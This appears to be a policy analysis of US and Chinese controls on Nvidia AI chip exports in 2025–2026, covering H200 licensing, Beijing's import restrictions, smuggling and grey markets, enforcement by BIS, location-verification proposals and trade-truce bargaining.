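In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of a better chip, the H200, to China. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted to place large orders if Beijing agreed, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial's *ByteDance, Alibaba 'Looking to Place Big Orders' For Nvidia's H200*. Officials from the industry ministry and the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, called those two companies and Tencent to an "emergency meeting" and asked how many H200s they would need. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* adds that the officials were considering import limits tied to domestic purchases, so a company might have to show that it was also investing in chips from Huawei or its smaller Chinese rival Cambricon.

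In January 2026, as the American rule on the H200 took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told customs agents the chip was not permitted to enter China. Officials also told technology companies not to buy it unless they had to. They gave these instructions privately, so companies had no published rule to challenge.

Beijing relaxed its position in July. It planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of H200s if they could explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The NDRC approves each purchase separately. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 H200s each (cited in Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). According to James, the American licences allowed each company up to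 about 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland.

### Approved, ordered and delivered

The number of chips the US licenses for China can be far higher than the number delivered, though reports about the H200 often treat a licence as a delivery. The US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million in the applications, according to licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and cited in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Tencent's figure is above the ceiling of 100,000 that James gives, perhaps because it includes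 AMD chips.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting to enter the mainland (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via CNA). Hong Kong counts as part of China under the EAR but runs its own customs. A chip sent there can therefore count against an American licence for China without reaching a data centre on the mainland.

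| Stage | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to Washington | 3.4 million | Licensing data, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by Washington | 879,000 | The same data |
| Beijing's planned total, H200s only | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | Press report, July 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people, November 2026 |
| H200s received by major internet companies | About 10,000 each for several companies | Unnamed people, August and November 2026 |

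Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. If each had received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000, or 11 per cent of the number approved by May. The true share is probably lower, because the reports mention only "several" recipients.

Nvidia's accounts are roughly consistent with deliveries of about 10,000 chips each to six to ten companies. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The manufacturer's prices in the two smuggling deals that Epoch AI documented were $25,000 and $37,500 a chip. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy between 64,000 and 96,000 chips.

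It is harder to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong. At the same prices, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion to $22.5 billion, at least six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales earlier, or distributors may hold chips that do not yet count as sold to Chinese customers. The two sources may also have overestimated the stock.

There is no reliable total for orders. The large orders that ByteDance and Alibaba discussed in December 2025 depended on Beijing's consent, and companies may ask for more chips than they expect to get. Chinese companies have ordered less powerful chips in much greater numbers. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which stay within the American limits, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets these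 cards in, Chinese companies will have another large, lawful alternative to the restricted chips.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain the halt, since Nvidia gains little by adding to a stock that customers cannot collect. But Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier, and Washington had announced its new rule on rented chips the day before. Nvidia may have wanted to avoid further criticism in Congress, so the halt is poor evidence about Chinese demand or compliance.

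### Why Beijing lets in only some chips

Beijing wants Chinese companies to have enough computing power to compete in AI, but it also wants them to buy Chinese chips. A company that can get as many H200s as it likes has little reason to spend money adapting its software to Huawei's processors. If the company has to use those processors, Huawei gains revenue and experience, but the company's AI models may fall behind.

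The restrictions make sense as an attempt to balance these aims. Officials want companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference, according to a report by The Information cited by CNA. Chinese chips can replace H200s more easily in inference than in training, so this division protects a market for Huawei where AI companies lose the least by using domestic chips. Analysts told Feng that the July easing was a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve a shortage of training chips while domestic chipmakers caught up.

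The requirement to keep most chips outside the mainland also fits this explanation. A Chinese company that uses H200s abroad still gets the computing power, while new data centres inside China remain a market for domestic chips. Beijing has been stricter with facilities it pays for. In 2025 it barred government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips, Asia Financial reports.

Officials have also cited security as a reason for caution about American chips, and relying on them is risky because Washington can change its rules at any time. This concern and support for Huawei both favour domestic chips, so it is difficult to say which matters more. But if security were the only reason, Beijing would be unlikely to let companies train their best models on H200s.

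How long the restrictions last probably depends on Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia in 2026, and James cites a leaked, unconfirmed transcript that also points to a shortage of Huawei chips. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong thinks Beijing's priority is to end China's dependence on the United States within two to three years, according to The Business Times. If he is right, Beijing may let in more Nvidia chips when shortages become severe, and fewer as Huawei's production grows.

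### Whether companies obeyed

The argument that Chinese companies obey unwritten orders is that they bought fewer H200s than they wanted. They discussed large orders within days of Trump's announcement. They had American licences, and Nvidia was willing to sell, but known deliveries to the mainland are a small fraction of what Washington approved.

The RTX Pro 6000D is a better test of whether companies obey Beijing than the H200, which customs officers could stop at the border whatever the companies wanted. The regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, so they had to change their own behaviour before any shipment reached customs. The *Financial Times* report describes the order but not how fully each company followed it. The collapse in H20 sales suggests that such instructions work, although it had other possible causes.

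Large technology companies have strong reasons to comply. They need Beijing's approval for many other parts of their business, and an order for tens of thousands of chips is almost impossible to hide from a government that controls customs and the companies' licences. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud provider SuperCloud, told Reuters that he expected the leading companies to buy many H200s but "in a low-key manner". That suggests the companies worried about how the purchases would look even if officials permitted them.

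Some smaller buyers appear to have obtained H200s. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, CNA reports. The buyers were probably getting around both Beijing's import restrictions and American export controls. Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October 2026, even though it is state-run and so might seem among the easiest buyers for Beijing to control.

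Beijing can therefore probably stop large companies from openly buying chips in bulk, but it may not be able to stop every sale by a dealer, or be willing to enforce American law. Blocking the H200 helped Huawei, and blocking smuggled Blackwells would too, but it would also deprive Chinese AI developers of chips they cannot get from any lawful supplier.

### What the open resale market shows

Dealers in China advertise restricted chips online, universities name them in public tenders, and companies have listed them as security for loans. Beijing could be allowing this trade deliberately, paying it little attention or trying to limit it without much success. Even if it can keep hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, it may not be able to close this market.

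There is some evidence that particular public bodies tolerate the trade. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, ordered four restricted A100s, and the ministry is one of the two that questioned companies about their H200 orders. In Shanghai, a lender owned by a local government agency accepted a server with Blackwell chips as security. The people involved evidently did not expect punishment. These cases do not establish that national leaders have approved the trade.

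Indifference would explain the same cases. Selling the chips is legal in China, so an official who learns of a sale has no obvious reason to act just because it breaks an American rule. The documented purchases by public institutions are also small. A government that cares mainly about its domestic chip industry would ignore a purchase of four A100s and watch for orders that might threaten Huawei's sales, such as one for 100,000 H200s.

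Smuggling as a whole, however, is large enough to matter for both Chinese AI and Huawei. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about the same total processing performance as 600,000 H100s, so on these figures Beijing's restrictions were holding back more computing power than smugglers brought into the country in all of 2025. Officials paying close attention to those H200s would very likely have noticed the smuggling too.

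Chinese authorities may have noticed the smuggling and been unable to stop it, since a few servers hidden among other goods are harder to detect than a declared shipment of thousands of chips. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports, at first to enforce instructions not to buy chips that could be lawfully exported, and later to catch smuggled ones too. If this is correct, Beijing was trying to limit the trade, though probably to protect domestic chipmakers rather than to help Washington.

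High mainland prices suggest that the border checks have some effect. By the end of October 2026, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. One person told Reuters that this was about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Growing demand for AI could also have raised the price, but if dealers could easily bring chips across from Hong Kong, the 600,000 unused chips there should have pushed it back down.

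The same source said that servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (around $3 million). That is about three times the grey-market price reported for a B300 server earlier in 2026, so either prices had risen sharply or the source was describing larger machines. These are asking prices from one person, and actual sale prices may have been lower.

Beijing's restrictions on lawful imports make smuggling more profitable, because a buyer refused an H200 by the NDRC may turn to a smuggler, just as a buyer refused by Washington might. More American licences will do little to reduce demand for smuggled chips as long as the licensed chips stay in Hong Kong.

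The evidence fits a government that controls bulk imports closely but has less control over small sales, or less interest in them. Its treatment of smuggled Blackwells is the hardest to explain. Records of seizures and prosecutions would help, especially if they showed what happens to the chips afterwards. Officials would be limiting the trade if they destroyed the chips or sent them back, but if they resold them to Chinese AI companies, they would be collecting a penalty while keeping the computing power in the country.

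### Chinese laws against foreign controls

China has laws that could forbid companies to follow American controls, but their effect depends on which transaction is at issue.

The Commerce Ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021. They apply when a foreign law wrongly stops Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. An affected Chinese company must report this to the ministry within 30 days. The government can then issue a prohibition order, which forbids companies to recognise or obey the foreign law. A company can ask for an exemption, but anyone who obeys the foreign law without one can be fined, or sued by a Chinese company that lost money as a result.

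The rules focus on third countries, so they do not obviously apply when Nvidia refuses to export a chip from the United States to China. They fit better when American law stops a Malaysian data centre from renting chips to a company in Shenzhen. Even then, a prohibition order would be difficult to use. It could require the Chinese customer to ignore the American rule, but the customer cannot use the chips if the Malaysian operator cuts off access. A Chinese court has little power over an operator with no business or property in China.

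The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader. It forbids any organisation or individual from carrying out or helping to carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign country takes against Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed can sue in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze the property of people and organisations involved in such measures, refuse them visas and ban business with them. Regulations issued in March 2025 allow ministries to summon companies that help carry out foreign measures and order them to stop.

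Beijing has invoked the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against an American chip control, but to defend Huawei's chips rather than to secure access to Nvidia's. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been developed or produced in breach of US export controls, so using them could also be a breach. The Commerce Ministry called on Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", according to Star Tribune's *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend*. About a week later the ministry warned that anyone who carried out the American measure, or helped to, might be violating the law.

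This creates a problem for a company with business in both countries. In BIS's view, an international bank that uses Ascend processors in its Shanghai office risks American penalties. If the bank removes them and says that BIS told it to, it risks a lawsuit or an official summons in China. The bank would be safer choosing other chips for a commercial reason, such as cost or software, and not mentioning the American guidance. Outsiders might then struggle to tell whether it was following US law.

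Chinese buyers of licensed H200s face a similar conflict, because the American terms require them to screen their users. A Chinese cloud company that turned away a university for being on the Entity List would be applying an American restriction to a Chinese organisation inside China. The university could argue that this violates the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Yet Beijing let some companies import H200s under these terms, so it was apparently willing to accept the screening requirement in return for the chips. A Chinese court could still side with a rejected customer.

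The conflict between US and Chinese law has usually been less severe for foreign suppliers in practice than the laws suggest. US law bars a server maker from selling H100s to a blacklisted Chinese university, and the university could try to sue the server maker's Chinese subsidiary for refusing. But punishing every supplier that follows American rules would drive away companies whose other products China still needs. Selective warnings let Beijing protect Huawei without forcing all of these companies to choose between the US and Chinese markets.

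### Minerals as a bargaining tool

Beijing has had more success changing American controls by limiting exports that the United States needs. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by a company on the Entity List. The change could have affected tens of thousands of companies, according to *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Both governments then suspended their measures as part of a trade truce.

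The outcome was more useful to Chinese companies than a blocking order would have been. A subsidiary of a listed company could again buy many American goods without a licence, and its suppliers no longer had to choose which of two countries' laws to obey. The BIS suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, when the truce also ends.

The Business Times describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds back new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing to American buyers. Each government doubts that the other is keeping its side. US officials have complained that rare earth magnets arrive too slowly and accuse Beijing of doing only the minimum, while Beijing regards the rule of November 2026 as a breach. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, calls extensions of the truce "compliance periods", according to Arab News' *US, China buy time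 with trade truce as pressure builds*.

China's position in minerals makes these threats credible. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to the Biden administration's chip controls, and suspended the ban in November 2025.

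This suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, eleven days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips. Beijing could therefore have retaliated by letting the suspension expire.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen summit

The rule came three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures only "if the US persists". The ministry also asked for talks, which left room for a settlement before it had to act.

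Chinese companies had reason to want a strong response. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics pointed out that Washington was presenting the rule as closing loopholes. If Beijing accepted that description, it could treat the truce as intact.

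Trump and Xi avoided an open dispute. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi said disagreements that could not be resolved immediately should be managed so they did not escalate. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, a Bloomberg report, interprets this as a veiled reference to the new American measures. Both governments promised to cooperate more on AI and to draw up a plan for a stable relationship. The Chinese account announced no change to the rule, which took effect on the day of the meeting.

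Trump told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced, CNA reports. Washington similarly allowed sales of the H200 to China after newer chips had replaced it. A delayed release would do little for a Chinese company that needs Blackwells now, and Beijing might restrict their import as well.

Beijing's most important decision, made after the summit, was to extend the suspension of its ban on mineral exports until 27 January. The Commerce Ministry did so on 24 November, the day after Washington put an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List. Letting the suspension lapse would have been the easiest way to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export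 control on strategic metals* (2026).

Even with the critical minerals ban suspended, exporters still need Chinese licences, and a separate ban on supplying American military users remains, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). She added that the extension lasts only two months and ends at about the same time as the truce. Beijing can therefore still threaten to reinstate the ban in the next round of talks.

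China had announced no retaliation by about 24 November, according to National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" for preventing further controls, since other members of his administration want stricter ones. Retaliation could weaken Trump's position against them and end a truce that benefits China, so Beijing's restraint does not mean that it accepts the rule. In Bloomberg's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that Beijing's decision would ultimately depend on whether Washington changed the restrictions themselves.

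The Chinese government says the rule is illegitimate but has not publicly ordered Chinese companies to defy it, and their foreign suppliers have to obey it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia must therefore prepare for the February licence deadline while hoping that the two governments reach a deal first.

Beijing has several chances to bargain before that deadline. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, the truce expires on 10 January and the minerals suspension ends on 27 January. The talks may become harder. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and China's Commerce Ministry replied that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures", VOA reports. A new Congress with Democratic majorities also takes office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects both sides to retaliate more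 after that, and China to restrict rare earth exports again.

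## Whether enforcement changes behaviour

Since 2025 American authorities have charged more people with breaking the US chip controls and imposed much larger fines, so there is plenty of evidence that they catch offenders. It is harder to tell whether enforcement deters others and reduces the number of chips reaching China, because a broker who turns down an order leaves no record.

### Prosecutions and fines

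The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts civil and criminal penalties for export violations at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Indictments rose from 112 to 162. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the bureau's investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies, with prison sentences totalling 2,668 months, an average of 41 months per conviction, although some defendants got probation.

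These totals cover every kind of export. Those convicted include people who smuggled guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a machine tool to Russia. BIS completed 53 civil cases that year and imposed $108 million in penalties, of which Cadence Design Systems owed $95 million for supplying chip-design tools to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000 each.

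In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, over illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), the BIS head's testimony to Congress, also cites a $36 million settlement in a case involving Bosch. Both companies have money and customers in the United States, so they have to pay. Neither bought AI chips in China or smuggled them there.

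Prosecutors have pursued smugglers too. Besides the Texas and Super Micro cases, Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions a November 2025 indictment over chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Defendants in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

BIS's enforcement chief thinks the fines are too low. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) says BIS can impose a civil penalty for each violation of about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. He contrasts this with about $1.2 million under the rules for weapons exports. The difference matters only for sales below about $600,000, little more than the US list price of one B300 server, because twice the value of a larger sale already exceeds $1.2 million.

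For larger deals, the chance of having to pay matters more than the maximum. Suppose a smuggler keeps the profit from a deal but might have to pay the maximum fine. The smuggler breaks even when the probability of paying is

p = profit ÷ (2 × value of the goods)

In the two deals for which Epoch AI gives both prices, the gross profits were about $53 million on $50 million worth of chips and $50 million on $180 million worth. The formula gives a break-even chance of being fined of 53 per cent for the first deal and 14 per cent for the second. The first smuggler would therefore profit on average unless more than half of such deals led to the full fine. These figures leave out prison, which makes smuggling less attractive, but a shell company that has already passed on its profits may have no money left to pay a fine.

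### BIS's staff and money

Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The table combines his figures with those from Peters, CNAS and Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The years are fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's total budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
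| Enforcement funding | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | Not given | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | Not given | 25 | 65 |

Congress has not yet approved the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for BIS. The government is running on roughly the previous year's funding until 11 December 2026, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

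Enforcement funding for 2026 is still below the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably made in the three cases CNAS examined. To deter smugglers, BIS has to make arrest or the loss of a supplier likely enough that fewer people take the risk, which does not require outspending them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says extra agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Peters's figures support him: in fiscal 2025, $87 million of funding produced $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But at least a third of that came from Cadence. Judging agents by the fines they bring in would give the agency a reason to pursue American companies that can pay, even though the person moving the chips may be a Hong Kong broker who can't.

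BIS also has only five years to bring a case, and Peters has asked Congress to extend the deadline to ten, according to Mondaq. A longer deadline would help investigators who start with a chip found in China and have to trace it back through several shell companies.

### The Entity List and the 50 per cent rule

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without a trial, but the harm to the company depends on how often BIS then grants licences to supply it. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. In the last nine months of 2025, BIS granted only 16 new ones. The current administration published this comparison, which makes it look good, but the figures suggest that being listed now harms a company much more.

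BIS added 142 organisations to the list in 2025. By July 2026 members of both parties were complaining that additions had stalled, Legis1 reports. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies four months later.

The list is most useful against established businesses, such as the cloud operator Megaspeed, because they are hard to replace. It is less useful against small brokers because, as critics point out, a smuggler can easily replace a shell company on the list with a new one. The new company still has to convince a server maker that it can use thousands of chips.

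The suspended rule on affiliates at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations would make it harder to replace a listed company with one of its affiliates. The rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent, which together reach the threshold. The rule would not automatically apply if a listed company owned 49 per cent and appointed every director, because it depends on ownership rather than control.

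The suspension of the Affiliates Rule now runs until 10 January 2027, after which the rule will return unchanged unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that even during the suspension, an exporter that knows a listed organisation owns part of its customer must find out how large that stake is.

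For controlled AI chips, the rule would change little, because sellers already need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent. It would matter more for other American goods, and for subsidiaries of listed companies from outside China, such as Megaspeed. The rule would not cover a front company owned by an unlisted individual.

The list may deter Chinese companies less because rare earths played a part in the suspension, so a company can hope that its government will negotiate the penalty away.

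### What suppliers can check

Nvidia and the server makers know more about their customers than BIS does, but they earn money from every sale. The Super Micro indictment and Megaspeed's refusal to open all its boxes show how easily a buyer can mislead an inspector, particularly if someone at the supplier helps. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records.

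Suppliers do respond to pressure. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI computing power, to use software that reports where their chips are. It also promised to keep inspecting chips at customers' sites, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia made these commitments during a scandal and with legislation approaching, so they are better evidence that political pressure works on suppliers than that fines do.

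Checking buyers inside China may be getting harder. A specialist quoted by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, said exporters used to be able to make Chinese distributors name their customers. He now expects less cooperation because Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions.

One way to counter suppliers' conflict of interest is to pay their employees to report violations. CNAS proposes a scheme like that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. CNAS calculates that tips to the SEC have led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Such a reward could have tempted anyone who knew about the dummy servers in the Super Micro case to report them. It would do less to expose a small group of brokers who all share in the profits.

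### Inspections inside China

American officials can visit a company in China to check on exported goods only if the Chinese Commerce Ministry agrees. In October 2022 BIS adopted a stricter policy on refusals. If a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and scrutiny. After another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List.

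Checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in the fiscal year ending September 2022 to 238 in the following year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS also removed dozens of Chinese companies from the Unverified List after successful visits. This is some of the best evidence that a threat to Chinese companies' supplies can change Beijing's behaviour. But China also ended its strict Covid restrictions in December 2022, which would have made visits easier in any case.

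BIS has not always followed up its checks. The Inspector General found 642 checks for the five years to September 2024, or one for every 14,600 exports. Most of those exports were probably harmless, so the ratio makes coverage look worse than it was. More seriously, BIS had left 99 of the checks open, including 23 it had never carried out. Because of delays in closing the rest, BIS did not open preliminary investigations in five cases and left companies off its watch list in 13. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors, and BIS accepted the recommendations.

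Inspections in China are useful mainly for chips that arrive under a licence, such as H200s, because a smuggled server has no declared Chinese owner to visit. To catch smuggling, officials have to visit the supposed buyer in a country such as Thailand or Malaysia and ask to see the machines. BIS completed 1,840 checks of all kinds in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year.

### Police and permits in other countries

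Police in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan can arrest brokers who never travel to the United States. So far they have brought a few cases, most of which are still unproven.

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to suppliers. It charged three men with fraud on that basis in the $390 million server case. A government can do less about goods that never enter its territory. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Megaspeed's chips went to other countries without entering Singapore, according to The Korea Times, so Singaporean customs officers could not inspect them.

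Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule gives its officers legal grounds to stop a shipment without applying US law. Officers do stop some shipments, such as the 72 servers seized in Kuala Lumpur. The August 2026 charges in Taiwan, where companies assemble many of the servers, increase the risk for people near the start of the supply chain.

These governments act partly because they want to keep buying American chips and partly because the US has made cooperation a condition of trade. BIS says recent US trade agreements with several countries require them to align with American controls and cooperate on enforcement. Smugglers can still move to a country with weaker checks. India, for example, is on one of the routes C4ADS documented but is not among the five countries for which the US added a licence requirement in November 2026.

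### Location checks

A chip that could prove where it is would make it much easier to enforce the rules after a sale. One method is to have the chip answer a coded message from a server whose position is known, and to time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

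If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. An owner can delay the response, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The method works less well in northern Vietnam or Taiwan, because a chip that is where it should be could still be close to China.

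A smuggler could keep the chip off the internet, or steal the secret key it uses to sign its replies and put the key in another machine. A slow network could also make a lawful chip look suspicious. But a chip that stops replying gives inspectors a reason to visit its owner. CNAS suggests that BIS could start by requiring location reports as a condition of export licences. The checks would miss most chips already smuggled into China, and they cannot show who is renting a chip.

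Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, which it offered to customers as an option. Reuters reports that it opposed a law that would make such checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia's decision to require its software abroad makes "infeasible" hard to defend. The concern that the mechanisms are untested is more reasonable, because software that works for honest customers may fail against someone trying to fake a chip's location.

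### The Chip Security Act

The proposed Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory by having the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable.

The act is close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it on 3 December 2026, shortly before Huang testified. As of 4 December, the leaders had not published the final text and both chambers still had to vote, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push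 for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by mid-November the White House had given technical advice on the chip measures but had not endorsed them.

The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. A House committee approved a related licensing bill by 42 votes to 2 in January, although the White House adviser David Sacks opposed it (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). A third measure, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

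Opponents say these measures would burden lawful trade and drive customers away. A former congressman writes in Townhall that Congress put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1998, and that foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

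The satellite example is a better argument against broad sales restrictions than against location checks. A customer in Malaysia can still buy a chip that reports its position, and the check probably adds little to a price of $25,000 or more. Some customers may object to being tracked, however. The Chinese government already objects, and its regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely. Compulsory tracking could give them another reason to keep licensed chips out of China.

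The complaint about paperwork is stronger for ordinary exporters. If the rule on affiliates returns, they will have to investigate who owns their customers even when they sell nothing related to AI. They may also get less help, since CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* adds that the budget request does not address the backlog of licence applications. A small company that misunderstands the rules may break them by accident and use up investigators' time.

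### ZTE and the loss of American parts

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows what it can take to make a large company comply. In March 2017 ZTE admitted that it had illegally sent American equipment to Iran. It agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion, including $300 million that it would owe only if it broke the settlement, and promised to discipline the employees involved.

In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining employees and had paid many of them their full bonuses. The department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American processors and on Google's software for its phones, and within a month it announced it had stopped its main business operations.

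To get the ban lifted, ZTE agreed in June to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior management, and accept for ten years a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. The ban ended in July.

ZTE's first penalty was one of the largest ever for an export violation, yet the company still deceived the Commerce Department. It accepted much harsher terms once a ban cut it off from the parts it needed. The ban worked because ZTE was a single, visible company that could not quickly replace its suppliers. But President Trump helped end the ban after speaking to Xi Jinping, so other companies could have concluded that Beijing might rescue them too.

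### Chinese banks and trade with Russia

In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Within weeks, large Chinese banks began to refuse or delay payments from Russia, including payments for ordinary goods, although the United States had not yet punished any of them.

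Business with Russia was worth far less to these banks than the ability to make payments in dollars. They also could not be sure which Russian customers had military links, so it was safer to turn many of them away. Beijing objected to the American sanctions but did not force the banks to ignore them.

The threat affected trade less than it affected the banks. Chinese exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16 per cent lower than a year earlier, partly because March 2023 had been unusually strong. The banks with most to lose had responded to the threat, but payments for much of the trade then moved to small regional banks with little dollar business, or to intermediaries. Exports for the whole of 2024 were about 4 per cent higher than in 2023.

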